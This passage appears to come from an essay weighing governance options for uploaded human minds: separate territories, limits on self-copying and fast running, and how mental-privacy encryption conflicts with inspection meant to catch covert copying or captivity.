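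Separate jurisdictions might avoid the problem. Uploads would have full political rights in their own territory, and could visit or work in human countries without voting there. In one version, humans keep the Earth and uploads get the rest of the reachable universe. An upload could leave a bad job for a territory that guaranteed its citizens a computer to run on, although it would still have to get its file there. The plan conflicts with Hanson's advice to integrate uploads.

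*3. Uploading* favours tighter controls, on the grounds that uploads are human and humans can't be trusted with great power. An uploaded Stalin who could make himself far cleverer than everybody else would endanger other uploads as well as humans. The essay would either forbid uploads to use most of their special abilities, such as copying themselves and running fast, or allow it under certain conditions. These might include giving up mental privacy, accepting changes to their values, or living under the supervision of an AI system that reliably cares about everyone.

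Such conditions conflict with Sandberg's safeguards. Encryption that keeps an employer out of an upload's mind could also hide an upload secretly copying itself into an army, or a slave owner with a million captives. An inspector that discards its memories might resolve the conflict, since it could look for armies and captives without revealing anyone's thoughts. Stricter supervision is reasonable for an upload that wants to run a thousand times faster than its neighbours and redesign its own mind, but much harder to justify for a worker whose employer chose its speed and who can't afford to make a single copy.
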